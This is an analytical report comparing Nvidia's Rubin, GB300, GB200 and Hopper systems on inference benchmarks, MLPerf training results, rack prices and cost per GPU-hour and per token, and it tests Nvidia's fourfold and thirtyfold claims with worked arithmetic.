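Benchmark results depend on who tuned each system and how recently. On 9 November, Epoch AI published an index that estimates a chip's capacity using a model of how inference works. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The index applies the same agentic workloads to every chip and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents, so a chip with half the GB300's estimated capacity scores 0.5.

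By this measure, GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon, even though its eight-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. GB300 has 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of the B300, which uses the same Blackwell Ultra silicon but comes in groups of eight GPUs instead of 72.

The difference also affects estimates of the world's total capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used the index and chip sales data and found that capacity for agentic work grew nearly twice as much as eight-bit computing power, which rose 2.6 times.

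Nexithon's account of the index gives no score for Rubin. A score anywhere near 25 would be surprising. Between the H100 and GB300, Nvidia raised memory per GPU from 80 to 288 gigabytes and the number of closely linked GPUs from 8 to 72, which made it much easier to run a very large model with long contexts. Rubin has the same memory size and group size as GB300, so its improvement has to come from faster arithmetic, memory and links. A Rubin score would be a useful check on the benchmark results because it wouldn't depend on how well anyone had tuned a particular GB300 rack, though it would depend on Epoch's assumptions.

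### What happened to Blackwell's thirtyfold claim

In March 2024 Nvidia claimed that GB200 NVL72 would run large language models up to 30 times as fast as the same number of H100 GPUs. The figure was a projection for a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, at 20 tokens per second per user. Later tests reached similar or larger multiples, but mostly with the newer GB300, with different models and in different units.

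In SemiAnalysis' comparison of GB200 with the H100 on DeepSeek R1, described in the previous section, tokens were 7 times cheaper on GB200 at the slowest of three speeds and 20 times cheaper at the fastest. LMSYS's *Unlocking 25x Inference Performance with SGLang on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (February 2026) reported a 25-fold gain for GB300 over Hopper. That month Nvidia cited InferenceX data showing up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt, according to *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026). In a later comparison on DeepSeek R1 with the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, Nvidia put the figure at up to 40 times.

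Results varied even more on agent workloads. On AgentX, Nvidia found that GB300 had up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80 times with Kimi K3. AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting speed targets. On that benchmark, GB300 served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, according to TechDefused.

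The 80 arises because Kimi K3's weights need about 1,490 gigabytes, while eight Hopper H200 GPUs hold only 1,128, so the model has to be split across servers connected by much slower links. SemiAnalysis found that Hopper could barely run the model. Rubin doesn't have this advantage over GB300, since a rack of either can hold the model several times over.

Software released after launch supplied a large part of Blackwell's gain. The July SemiAnalysis article makes a rough estimate possible, because it compares the cost of Rubin's tokens with GB200 results from both 2025 and July 2026. Dividing one of Rubin's advantages by the other gives GB200's own improvement over that period:

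| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's cost advantage over GB200, 2025 results | Rubin's cost advantage over GB200, July 2026 results | GB200's own improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | just over 2x | about 1.5x | about 1.4x |
| 150 | about 8x | between 1.5x and 3x | between 2.7x and 5.3x |
| 200 | about 5x | about 3x | about 1.7x |

Some of this may reflect differences between CoreWeave's and SemiAnalysis' setups, as well as newer software. It does fit with CoreWeave's statement that inference results on its own GB200 racks "improved substantially" in the months after launch. In February 2026, LMSYS was still planning to add multi-token prediction to its GB300 setup, so even its 25-fold result didn't include every major optimisation. Performance on new models can improve much faster. It rose a hundredfold in the first 26 days after DeepSeek V4's release, according to SemiAnalysis'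 article list, though that gain reflects how poor the first version was more than it reflects the chips.

A buyer who had budgeted for a thirtyfold gain from GB200 on the day it arrived would have been disappointed, particularly for services running at moderate speeds. Rubin may start closer to its potential because it can run Blackwell's kernels, the low-level programs that engineers had to rewrite from scratch in the move from Hopper to Blackwell. vLLM also supported several large models on Rubin from the start.

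Rubin's early software barely uses some features that would bring further gains. One replaces each weight with a three-bit code that the chip looks up in a small table, so that Kimi K3's weights would take about 3.1 bits each instead of the usual 4.25. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this would cut the weights from about 1,490 to 1,090 gigabytes, leaving 26% less to read for each token. Its effect on accuracy would need testing.

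Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's lead over GB200 to widen as its software matures. Features that only Rubin has would widen it, but the two generations now share much of their code. Any improvement that speeds up both equally would lower an operator's costs without strengthening the case for replacing its existing Blackwell racks with Rubin.

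## Training a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of the GPUs

Nvidia's claim that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 comes from a simulation, and Rubin's higher peak speed accounts for most of the reduction. In the first published training benchmarks, from November 2026, Rubin was up to twice as fast as GB300, which implies roughly 2.3 to 3.2 times the speed of GB200. The model in that comparison was about a fifteenth the size of the one Nvidia simulated.

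### What the footnote leaves out

Nvidia's footnote describes a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Huang called the result "our simulation projection" in his January keynote, according to the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. He said Nvidia had scaled the model up from DeepSeek's design and named it "DeepSeek++". For comparison, he said Elon Musk's Grok 5 would have about seven trillion parameters.

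The footnote omits the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token), the number format and the utilisation on each rack. Without these, nobody can reproduce the GPU counts.

Nvidia's chart in the June datasheet doesn't give the GPU counts either. It labels the gap between the two racks "1/4", on an axis that runs from 4,000 to 128,000 GPUs. If both results lie within that range and differ by a factor of four, the Rubin system has between 4,000 and 32,000 GPUs and the GB200 system between 16,000 and 128,000.

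### The arithmetic

A standard approximation gives the size of a training run:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 covers one multiplication and one addition per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about twice as much work when the system calculates how to adjust the weights. Experts that a token doesn't visit do no arithmetic for it, so only active parameters count. The number of GPUs is then:

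GPUs = operations ÷ (seconds available × peak speed × utilisation)

Suppose the model has 300 billion active parameters, 3% of the total, and both racks achieve 30% of their dense NVFP4 peak.

1. The run takes 6 × 300 billion × 100 trillion operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁶.
2. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds.
3. A Rubin GPU at 30% of 35 petaflops performs 2.7 × 10²² operations in that time, so the run needs about 6,600 of them.
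4. A GB200 GPU at 30% of 10 petaflops performs 7.8 × 10²¹, so the run needs about 23,100.

Both counts fit within the range of Nvidia's chart, but many others would too. Kimi K2 activates about 3% of its parameters and DeepSeek-V3 about 5.5%. If "DeepSeek++" kept DeepSeek-V3's share, it would have 550 billion active parameters and need about 12,100 Rubin GPUs or 42,400 GB200 GPUs. The ratio would still be 3.5 because model size cancels out.

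To raise the ratio from 3.5 to four, Rubin needs about 14% better utilisation than GB200. In the example, Rubin would need 34.3% against 30% for GB200, which would reduce the Rubin count to 5,800. That isn't a large improvement to assume in a simulation. Some of the difference could be rounding, since "one-fourth" might stand for a ratio of 3.7 or 3.8.

Nvidia makes a second fourfold claim in the same datasheet, this time for its eight-GPU servers. It compares HGX Rubin NVL8 with HGX B200 for training DeepSeek-R1 on 15 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,000. Nvidia says the newer server has four times the peak NVFP4 training speed, so here peak speed alone accounts for the full ratio.

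### Where another 14% could come from

Faster links between experts could help explain the lower GPU count. In training, the GPUs exchange token data at each mixture-of-experts layer when the model makes a prediction, and again, in reverse, when the system calculates adjustments to the model's weights. Engineers try to schedule this traffic while the GPUs are computing, so that it stays "hidden behind compute", as Nvidia put it when describing its June 2026 benchmark runs. Traffic that can't overlap with computation leaves the arithmetic units idle.

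But Rubin's arithmetic has sped up more than its links. Suppose a training step on GB200 takes 100 milliseconds. The GPUs compute for 80 of those and wait for data for the other 20. With computing 3.5 times as fast and links 1.7 times as fast, the step takes about 35 milliseconds on Rubin, a speedup of 2.9. A fourfold speedup would require finishing in 25 milliseconds, which leaves about 2 for waiting.

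Rubin would therefore have to overlap nearly all the traffic with computation, and it has less computing time in which to do so. If an exchange and the computation alongside it take equally long on GB200, the exchange takes twice as long as the computation on Rubin. Higher bandwidth mostly helps Rubin keep its 3.5-fold advantage. Increasing that advantage would require shorter delays between transfers or better scheduling. The "counted writes" feature described earlier might help with the delays.

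The connections between racks have improved more. Each Rubin GPU has two 800-gigabit links out of the rack, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a January commentary on the platform. GB200 systems typically have one 400-gigabit link per GPU, so bandwidth between racks has quadrupled per GPU. A large training run uses these links at every step to combine weight updates from many copies of the model, or of parts of it, in different racks.

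Rubin's memory, 1.5 times that of GB200, could also speed up training. To calculate the adjustments, a GPU needs the intermediate values from its earlier prediction. If they don't fit in memory, it discards some and computes them again. Repeating all of that work would add two operations per parameter to the usual six. If GB200 had to repeat half of it and Rubin none, GB200 would do seven operations for every six on Rubin. That would raise the ratio by 17%, taking it past four.

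### The same run in other number formats

The table repeats the calculation for other formats, still with 300 billion active parameters, 30% utilisation and a one-month deadline.

| Format of the arithmetic | GB200 GPUs | Rubin GPUs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 23,100 | 6,600 | 3.5 |
| FP8 | 46,300 | 13,200 | 3.5 |
| 85% NVFP4, 15% BF16 | 33,600 | 14,300 | 2.3 |
| BF16 | 92,600 | 57,900 | 1.6 |

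In BF16, Rubin would need 75% utilisation to reach a fourfold ratio over GB200 at 30%, which isn't realistic. Nvidia must therefore be assuming that most of the arithmetic uses four or eight bits. The third row is closer to Nvidia's published four-bit recipes, which keep some layers in higher precision.

The projection might also use different number formats on the two racks, since Nvidia gives no formats for either of its fourfold training claims. If GB200 trained in FP8 and Rubin in NVFP4, Rubin's peak throughput would be seven times GB200's, and Rubin could reach a fourfold gain with much lower utilisation than GB200. Nvidia gives the formats for one of its inference charts in the datasheet, which compares sparse NVFP4 on HGX Rubin NVL8 with dense NVFP4 on HGX B200.

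### The first training benchmarks

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Rubin first appeared in the v6.1 round, published on 16 November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared it with GB300 using the same number of GPUs for each test:

| Test | What it trains | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
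| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Mixture-of-experts language model | 1,024 | 2x |
| gpt-oss 20B | Mixture-of-experts language model | 64 | 1.6x |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense language model | 72 | 1.6x |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Small set of weights added to a dense language model | 72 | 1.5x |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5x |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Mixture-of-experts language model, by reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4x |
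| DLRMv4 | Recommender system | 128 | 1.4x |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 4.14 minutes on Rubin and 8.03 on GB300, a ratio of 1.94. DeepSeek-V3 is the largest model in the suite and the closest to the one in Nvidia's footnote. Its test is also the only one in which Nvidia compared the racks on more than 128 GPUs. Five of the other six comparisons would fit in a single rack, so they don't measure Rubin's faster connections between racks.

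The reinforcement-learning test combines inference with training. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, the system scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A gain of 1.4 times is surprisingly small, given that Rubin has at least 2.3 times GB300's dense four-bit speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Nvidia also ran this test on 1,024 Rubin GPUs, and it took 10.44 minutes. If a laboratory spends much of its training budget on reinforcement learning, the DeepSeek-V3 result may not apply to all of that budget.

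Nvidia describes its GB300 baseline as "highly optimized", and results from the June round support that. In June, CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300 GPUs. Training on 1,024 would have taken at most about 11.1 minutes then, and by November it took 8.03. GB300 therefore seems to have become up to 1.4 times as fast in five months, although the two runs may have differed in more than software. The training comparison doesn't use an outdated baseline like the one that inflated CoreWeave's inference result in July.

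Rubin's software is still improving. After the round, Nvidia reran three of the smaller tests with newer software and got faster times, which MLCommons has not verified.

### Converting the result to a GB200 baseline

Nvidia's fourfold claim uses GB200 as the baseline, so its GB300 comparison understates the relevant gain. In the June 2026 MLPerf round, GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 at the same scale, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. On DeepSeek-V3, GB300 was 1.2 times as fast with 256 GPUs and 1.65 times as fast with 8,192, based on the times Wccftech lists.

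Multiplying these by Rubin's 1.94 gives 2.3 to 3.2 times GB200. The range is wide because the GB300 lead depends on the number of GPUs. The higher figure is also less certain, since at 8,192 GPUs the GB300 system belonged to CoreWeave and the GB200 system to Nvidia. On the other six tests, even multiplying by the full 1.6 would put Rubin at only 2.2 to 2.6 times GB200.

The example run needed 23,100 GB200 GPUs. A gain of 2.3 to 3.2 times would reduce that to between 7,200 and 10,000 Rubin GPUs, while Nvidia's claim implies 5,800.

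Rubin's peak is 3.5 times GB200's in both NVFP4 and FP8, so the fourfold claim requires Rubin to reach 114% of GB200's utilisation. If the test used the same format on all three racks, its gain of 2.3 to 3.2 times means Rubin reached only 67% to 91%.

GB300's lead over GB200 suggests that 114% is possible. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-V3 in MXFP8 in June, and GB300's peak FP8 speed is no higher than GB200's. If the GB200 runs also used eight-bit precision, GB300's lead of 1.2 to 1.65 times must have come from something other than peak speed, perhaps its larger memory and faster network. Rubin has at least as much memory and at least as fast a network, so better software could still raise its utilisation.

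Moving the test to four bits wouldn't necessarily improve Rubin's lead over GB300, though. GB300's dense peak triples between FP8 and NVFP4 while Rubin's only doubles, so Rubin's advantage in peak speed would fall from 3.5 times to 2.3 times.

### What a four-minute run can't test

The DeepSeek-V3 run used about 71 GPU-hours on Rubin. The example run would use about 4.8 million, some 67,000 times as many. Frontier training runs can last weeks or months, so their effective speed depends on reliability as well as performance, as NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* acknowledges. The DeepSeek-V3 run took only four minutes, so a GPU was unlikely to fail and the model did not need to be saved regularly in case one did.

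The number of GPUs tested is another limit. According to Koparkar, going from 256 Rubin GPUs to 1,024 cut the DeepSeek-V3 time from 16 minutes to about four, about 97% of a perfect fourfold speedup. But 1,024 GPUs fill only about 14 racks, and the example run needs more than 90. The largest runs in the November round, with 10,240 GPUs each, used GB300 and GB200.

CoreWeave's June results on GB300 show how efficiency can fall at larger scale:

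| GB300 GPUs | Minutes to train DeepSeek-V3 | Speedup from doubling the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79x |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53x |

Very short runs tend to scale worse than long ones. Learning suffers if the batch of tokens processed between weight updates is too large, so adding GPUs leaves each one with a smaller share of a limited batch. A month-long run on 100 trillion tokens can use much larger batches, so neither these scaling losses nor Rubin's 97% at 1,024 GPUs predicts how a frontier run would scale.

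DeepSeek-V3 barely tests how either generation handles a model too large for one rack. A common rule of thumb allows 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, for the weights, their adjustments and the running averages that guide those adjustments. By that rule, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 11 terabytes, which fits in one rack of either generation. A 10-trillion-parameter model needs 160 terabytes, so a single copy takes at least eight Rubin racks or twelve GB200 racks. Those racks have to exchange data during every training step over links far slower than NVLink. This could favour Rubin, which needs fewer racks per copy and has faster links between them, but the published tests don't measure it.

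### Why a deadline turns speed into fewer GPUs

A faster GPU lets a laboratory finish a training run sooner, train a larger model or use fewer GPUs. Nvidia fixed the model and the deadline, so only the number of GPUs changes. If the laboratory instead replaced each of the 23,100 GB200 GPUs with a Rubin, the example run would take less than nine days at the 3.5-fold ratio.

These options would be equivalent if doubling the GPUs always doubled the speed. When it doesn't, a fixed deadline favours the faster chip, because the slower one needs a larger and less efficient cluster to meet it. In CoreWeave's June results, four times as many GPUs trained the model only 2.7 times as fast. A chip 2.7 times as fast as GB300 could therefore have matched the 8,192-GPU time with 2,048 GPUs, a quarter as many. Nvidia's projection may include some of this effect. With a longer deadline, both clusters could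 be smaller, and the ratio of their sizes would probably be closer to the ratio of the chips' speeds.

Smaller clusters also fail less often. The GPUs in a training run work in step, so one failure can stop them all until the system reloads a saved copy of the model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a failure occurs once every 50,000 GPU-hours and sets the run back 15 minutes.

| | GB200 | Rubin |
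|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 23,100 | 6,600 |
| Failures in a month | 333 | 95 |
| Average time between failures | 2.2 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Share of the month lost | 11.6% | 3.3% |

Rubin would have about 9% more productive time, which would raise the ratio from 3.5 to 3.8. If Nvidia's simulation includes failures, they alone could therefore account for more than half of the missing 14%.

The calculation assumes that both GPUs fail equally often, but a new GPU that draws more power may be less reliable. Nvidia says it has made Rubin racks easier to keep running, with health checks that need no downtime and switch trays that technicians can replace while the rack is working. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia also claims ten times the network resiliency from switches with built-in optics. The author expects these switches to help most in very large clusters, because they have fewer separate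 parts that can fail. Nvidia's datasheet has no failure rates for either generation, so a buyer would have to get them from a cloud provider or from its own first months of use.

The network shrinks less than the cluster does. In the fourfold case, 5,800 Rubin GPUs with 1,600 gigabits per second each have about the same total bandwidth out of their racks as 23,100 GB200 GPUs with 400. The operator has fewer GPUs to connect and coordinate but must still carry as much traffic to use all that bandwidth. At Huang's January figure of twice the power per rack, a quarter of the GPUs would use about half the electricity. The money saved depends on the price of each GPU, which the next section estimates.

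### How Blackwell's fourfold claim turned out

Nvidia made almost the same claim for Blackwell in March 2024. Huang said that training a 1.8-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in 90 days took 8,000 Hopper GPUs and 15 megawatts, and that 2,000 Blackwell GPUs could do it in the same time with 4 megawatts.

The first large benchmark results reached about half of that. In the June 2025 MLPerf round, Blackwell trained at least twice as fast as Hopper on clusters of the same size, according to CoreWeave. By November 2025, Nvidia had reached three times Hopper's speed on Llama 3.1 405B, using 2,560 GPUs of each generation. The Blackwell system finished in 18.79 minutes, and its speed per GPU had risen 42% since June.

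GB300 has probably closed the remaining gap on some tests. If it were 1.6 times as fast as GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B as well, it would be nearly five times as fast as Hopper. But GB300 came later, and customers who bought GB200 racks because of the 2024 claim didn't get that speed. Llama 3.1 405B is also a dense model with no traffic between experts, so these results don't directly test what Nvidia claimed. MLPerf didn't add its DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss pretraining tests until June 2026.

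Rubin has started closer to its target than Blackwell did, at an estimated 2.3 to 3.2 times GB200's speed compared with the four times Nvidia claims. It may also have less room to improve. Nvidia credits part of Blackwell's gains in 2025 to training in NVFP4, a four-bit format that Hopper's hardware doesn't support. GB200 and GB300 both support it, so switching to NVFP4 would speed up Blackwell racks as well as Rubin ones.

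## Putting prices on the performance ratios

A Rubin GPU costs about 1.9 times as much per hour to own as a GB200 GPU and at least 1.5 times as much as a GB300 GPU, so it saves money only if its speedup exceeds those ratios. In published inference tests, Rubin's tokens are between 1.5 and about 19 times cheaper, apart from one Nvidia claim of 35 times. The savings in training are much smaller. If training needs a quarter as many GPUs, as Nvidia claims, Rubin would halve the cost compared with GB200. The speeds measured so far would cut it by only 16% to 40%, and some jobs would cost more on Rubin than on GB300.

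### Rack prices

Nvidia doesn't publish rack prices, so the available figures come from analysts, purchase orders and unnamed sources. SemiAnalysis puts a GB200 rack at $3.1 million for a large cloud company, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. The best-supported GB300 price is about $5 million, from *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost* by the venture capital firm Wing, which reviewed recent purchase orders in August 2026.

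Investment banks supply most of the Rubin price estimates. Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*), and Bank of America estimates $6 million to $9 million (MPAK, 2026, *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*). The hardware site 3DTested gives prices for all three racks but does not name its source for the Blackwell ones.

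| Estimate | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | $3.1M | | |
| Wing, from purchase orders | | about $5M | |
| Morgan Stanley | | about $4M | $7.8M |
| Bank of America | | about $4M | $6M–9M |
| 3DTested | $2.8M–3.4M | $6M–6.5M | $5M–7M, up to $8.8M |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | | | $9.1M |

The price estimates for GB200 agree fairly well. GB300 is a bigger problem for a buyer, because estimates range from $4 million to $6.5 million and it is the rack most people would compare with Rubin.

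### How Bernstein reached $9.1 million

The research firm Bernstein published the most detailed estimate on 8 June 2026. 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗*, listed its parts for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

| Part of the rack | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs at $55,000 | $3.96M |
| 36 Vera CPUs | $0.18M |
| High-bandwidth memory for the GPUs (HBM4) | $1.09M |
| Memory for the CPUs | $0.80M |
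| Flash storage | $1.28M |
| Networking | $1.27M |
| Cooling and power supply | $0.31M |
| Remainder | about $0.2M |

Memory and storage come to $3.2 million, over a third of the total. Bernstein's total is higher than the roughly $8 million the press had reported. Bernstein argued that the lower figure relied on outdated memory prices, which would put memory and storage at about $2 million. That $1.2 million difference accounts for nearly the whole gap between the two totals.

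HBM4 cost about $16.60 per gigabyte in June, and Bernstein expected the price to reach $53 by 2027, when Rubin would ship in large volumes. A Rubin rack holds 20,736 gigabytes of HBM4, which would cost $1.1 million at the forecast price, up from $0.34 million at the June price. Zafar notes in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein also expected Nvidia to pass the increase on to customers.

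A month later, Bank of America assumed a memory price of only $18.40 per gigabyte. At that price, Bernstein's rack would cost about $8.4 million. The $9.1 million figure is therefore best treated as a 2027 price that depends on a steep rise in memory costs, and a rack delivered in 2026 may well have cost less.

A rack's cost also depends on how much memory it has. Each Vera CPU can have 1 or 1.5 terabytes, according to Chu and colleagues. Bernstein thought a shortage might lead Nvidia to ship racks with less memory and let customers add more later. If Bernstein's $0.8 million estimate covers the larger size, the smaller one would save about $270,000 per rack.

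### From a rack to a gigawatt

Large operators often plan by the gigawatt, because the power supply limits how many racks they can install. Bernstein's calculation has three steps:

1. Racks use about 78% of a data centre's electricity, and each Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts. A gigawatt therefore supports about 3,550 racks.
2. At $9.1 million each, they cost $32.3 billion.
3. Land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment add $15 billion, for a total of about $47 billion.

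Bernstein's equivalent for Blackwell is $40.5 billion, so a gigawatt of Rubin costs 17% more.

The Blackwell baseline is probably GB200. Bernstein's figures for computing power per gigawatt imply about 5,930 Blackwell racks at 132 kilowatts each. An earlier Bernstein estimate, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), implies the same number of racks and is explicitly for the GB200. That estimate put the cost at only $35 billion per gigawatt, which would make a gigawatt of Rubin 35% more expensive rather than 17%.

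The capital cost per GPU rises by much more than 17% because a gigawatt powers fewer Rubin GPUs. Including a share of the building, it is about $185,000 per Rubin GPU, compared with $95,000 per Blackwell GPU.

Operators can also adjust Rubin's power use. Hashrate Index lists about 190 kilowatts per rack at the efficient setting and 230 at the fastest. Chu and colleagues report that the faster setting raises rack power by 20% but performance by far less. By Bernstein's method, a gigawatt would support 4,100 racks at 190 kilowatts each, and the cost would rise to about $52 billion. The operator would get more tokens from its power supply, but each rack would be slightly slower for the same purchase price. The setting with the lowest cost per token may therefore not be the one that produces the most tokens per megawatt.

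### What a GPU-hour costs

Ibarra and colleagues estimate the full cost of owning each system, including hardware, electricity and the data centre, at $3.57 per GPU-hour for Rubin, $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. Rubin costs 1.51 times as much as GB300 and 1.94 times as much as GB200.

Bernstein's figures support the first ratio. Bernstein spreads the capital cost over six years and puts electricity at $1.3 billion per gigawatt-year, using a fairly high price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If every GPU ran all the time, the cost would be $4.10 per hour for Rubin and $2.16 for Blackwell, before interest and maintenance. Both are higher than SemiAnalysis' estimates, but their ratio is 1.9.

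The ratio to GB300 is less certain. With Bernstein's price for Rubin and Wing's figures of $5 million and 140 kilowatts for GB300, Rubin's capital cost per GPU is 1.7 times GB300's. If GB300 were priced at $4 million, the ratio would be about 2.

Renters pay much more than these ownership costs. On CoreWeave's December price list, a GB200 GPU costs $13.77 per hour on demand (without a long-term commitment), more than seven times SemiAnalysis' estimate of the cost of owning one. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed it at $10.50 in January, so the rate rose 31% in the year its successor arrived. The hourly price of the eight-GPU B200 server rose 67%, from $8.60 to $14.38 per GPU. Nebius also raised its B200 rate in October, from $7.15 to $8.50, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

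These rates vary with the contract as much as with the chip. CoreWeave charges $18.80 per hour for a B300 GPU on demand and $5.40 for spare capacity that it can take back. For GB300 racks, CoreWeave tells customers to contact its sales team, while SemiAnalysis puts the retail rate at about $5.

CoreWeave's price list does not include Rubin. In October Spheron, a cloud vendor, wrote that no provider had published an hourly rate for it. Until a buyer has a quote, the ownership ratio of 1.9 is a reasonable placeholder. Applied to CoreWeave's on-demand prices, it would put Rubin at about $27 per hour.

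But rents also depend on demand. If customers are short of capacity, a provider can charge more for a faster GPU and keep much of the saving. A customer can find its break-even rate by multiplying its current rate by the speedup it measures. Someone paying $13.77 an hour for GB200 who finds Rubin 4.8 times as fast would break even at $66. It is meaningless to compare Rubin's ownership cost with GB200's rental price, which would make Rubin look nearly four times cheaper per hour.

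### The cost of inference

Dividing CoreWeave's tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt by Bernstein's cost ratio of 1.17 gives an 8.6-fold gain in tokens per dollar. With Bernstein's older Blackwell figure, the gain would be 7.4-fold. SemiAnalysis used its own estimates for the same test and found a gain of nearly eightfold. For Nvidia's tenfold cost claim to hold at Bernstein's prices, Rubin would have to produce 11.7 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell.

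The table converts other published results using SemiAnalysis' hourly costs for gains per GPU. The second row instead uses a cost per megawatt 8% higher for Rubin than for GB300. This follows from SemiAnalysis' finding that, at the fastest speed both systems reached, Rubin delivered 5.4 times GB300's performance per megawatt and 5 times its performance per dollar.

| Test | Baseline | Rubin's throughput gain | Cost ratio | Tokens cheaper by |
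|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens per second per user | GB200, 2025 software | 10x per megawatt | 1.17 | 8.6x |
| CoreWeave and SemiAnalysis data, up to 100 tokens per second per user | GB300, July 2026 software | about 2x per megawatt | 1.08 | about 1.9x |
| vLLM, AgentX | GB200 | 7.8x per GPU | 1.94 | 4.0x |
| Cognition, its own SWE-2 workloads | GB200 | up to 4.8x | 1.94 | 2.5x |
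| Cognition, output during reinforcement learning | GB200 | 3.8x | 1.94 | 2.0x |
| Nvidia, MLPerf Endpoints with Kimi K3 | GB300 | 28x per GPU | 1.51 | 19x |

Cognition's results are probably the most useful for a company that runs coding agents. Patrizio reports that CoreWeave called the test the first inference benchmark a customer had run on Rubin. Cognition measured its own workload, but the numbers came out at a CoreWeave event and the larger one is a maximum. The saving of 2 to 2.5 times is well below tenfold.

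The Kimi K3 result gives $0.77 per million output tokens on Rubin and $14.24 on GB300, though poor tuning probably inflates the GB300 price. This per-GPU conversion puts the saving at 19 times. Converting per kilowatt, with Nvidia's elevenfold gain and Bernstein's figure of 1.17, gives 9.5 times, and the gap comes from Nvidia's generous power allotment for Rubin. The per-GPU conversion is better here because buyers pay mainly for GPUs, but a well-tuned GB300 would lower both estimates of the saving.

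Rubin's cost per token depends heavily on how fast each user receives tokens. Ibarra and colleagues put DeepSeek R1 at $4.18 per million output tokens when each user gets 350 tokens per second, which implies that running a megawatt of Rubin costs about $1,060 an hour. At that hourly cost, CoreWeave's throughput at 150 tokens per second per user would bring the cost down to about $0.37 per million, roughly an eleventh as much.

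Adding GPUs can also raise throughput per megawatt, but it saves much less money. Koparkar writes that Nvidia's power-management software can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. At Bernstein's prices, 40% more racks would raise the cost of a gigawatt from $47 billion to $60 billion. Even if throughput rose by the full 40%, tokens would be only about 10% cheaper.

### Nvidia's 30 and 35

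In August Koparkar claimed that Rubin delivers up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt and a cost per token up to 35 times lower. If both figures describe the same operating point, a megawatt of Rubin costs 14% less than a megawatt of GB300. Bernstein estimates that it costs 17% more than a megawatt of Blackwell, and SemiAnalysis estimates 8% more than GB300.

Nvidia's comparisons of GB300 with Hopper also show a smaller reduction in cost per token than gain per megawatt. In its technical post on the August results, Nvidia reports a fifteenfold gain per megawatt for GB300 and a cost per token up to 10 times lower than the H200's.

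Neither August post gives an hourly cost for Rubin. On its page about inference costs, Nvidia assumes $2.65 per hour for a GB300 GPU, 12% more than SemiAnalysis' July figure. That difference alone could explain Nvidia's two figures. SemiAnalysis' $3.57 for Rubin is 1.35 times $2.65, and a 220-kilowatt Rubin rack draws 1.57 times as much power as a 140-kilowatt GB300 rack. Dividing 1.35 by 1.57 gives 0.86, the same ratio that Nvidia's two figures imply. The match may be a coincidence, since Nvidia hasn't disclosed its inputs and the 140-kilowatt figure is approximate.

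A high purchase price for GB300 would have the same effect. By Bernstein's method, the pairing works if a Rubin rack costs Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million and a GB300 rack costs $6.3 million. 3DTested's range includes $6.3 million, but Wing's purchase orders point to a lower price. The two maximums may also come from different speeds, in which case prices can't be inferred from them.

A buyer who accepts the thirtyfold throughput gain should budget for tokens that are 26 to 28 times cheaper, rather than 35 times. This estimate applies only to a service that runs at around 160 tokens per second per user.

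### The cost of the training run

The dollar amounts here use the earlier example of a 30-day run with 300 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens. Each GPU runs for 720 hours, and its price per hour comes from SemiAnalysis' estimates of the hourly cost of ownership.

| System and assumption | GPUs | GPU-hours | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 23,100 | 16.6 million | $30.6M | |
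| Rubin, Nvidia's fourfold claim | 5,800 | 4.2 million | $14.9M | 51% |
| Rubin, ratio of peak speeds | 6,600 | 4.8 million | $17.0M | 45% |
| Rubin, higher benchmark estimate | 7,200 | 5.2 million | $18.5M | 40% |
| Rubin, lower benchmark estimate | 10,000 | 7.2 million | $25.7M | 16% |

Using a quarter of the GPUs at 1.94 times the price per GPU costs 49% as much. That percentage doesn't depend on the size of the run, but the dollar amounts do. Across the range of GPU counts that Nvidia's chart allows, the GB200 run would cost from $21 million to $170 million. Renting the example's GB200 GPUs at CoreWeave's on-demand rate would cost $229 million, although a customer that needs thousands of GPUs would normally negotiate a lower price.

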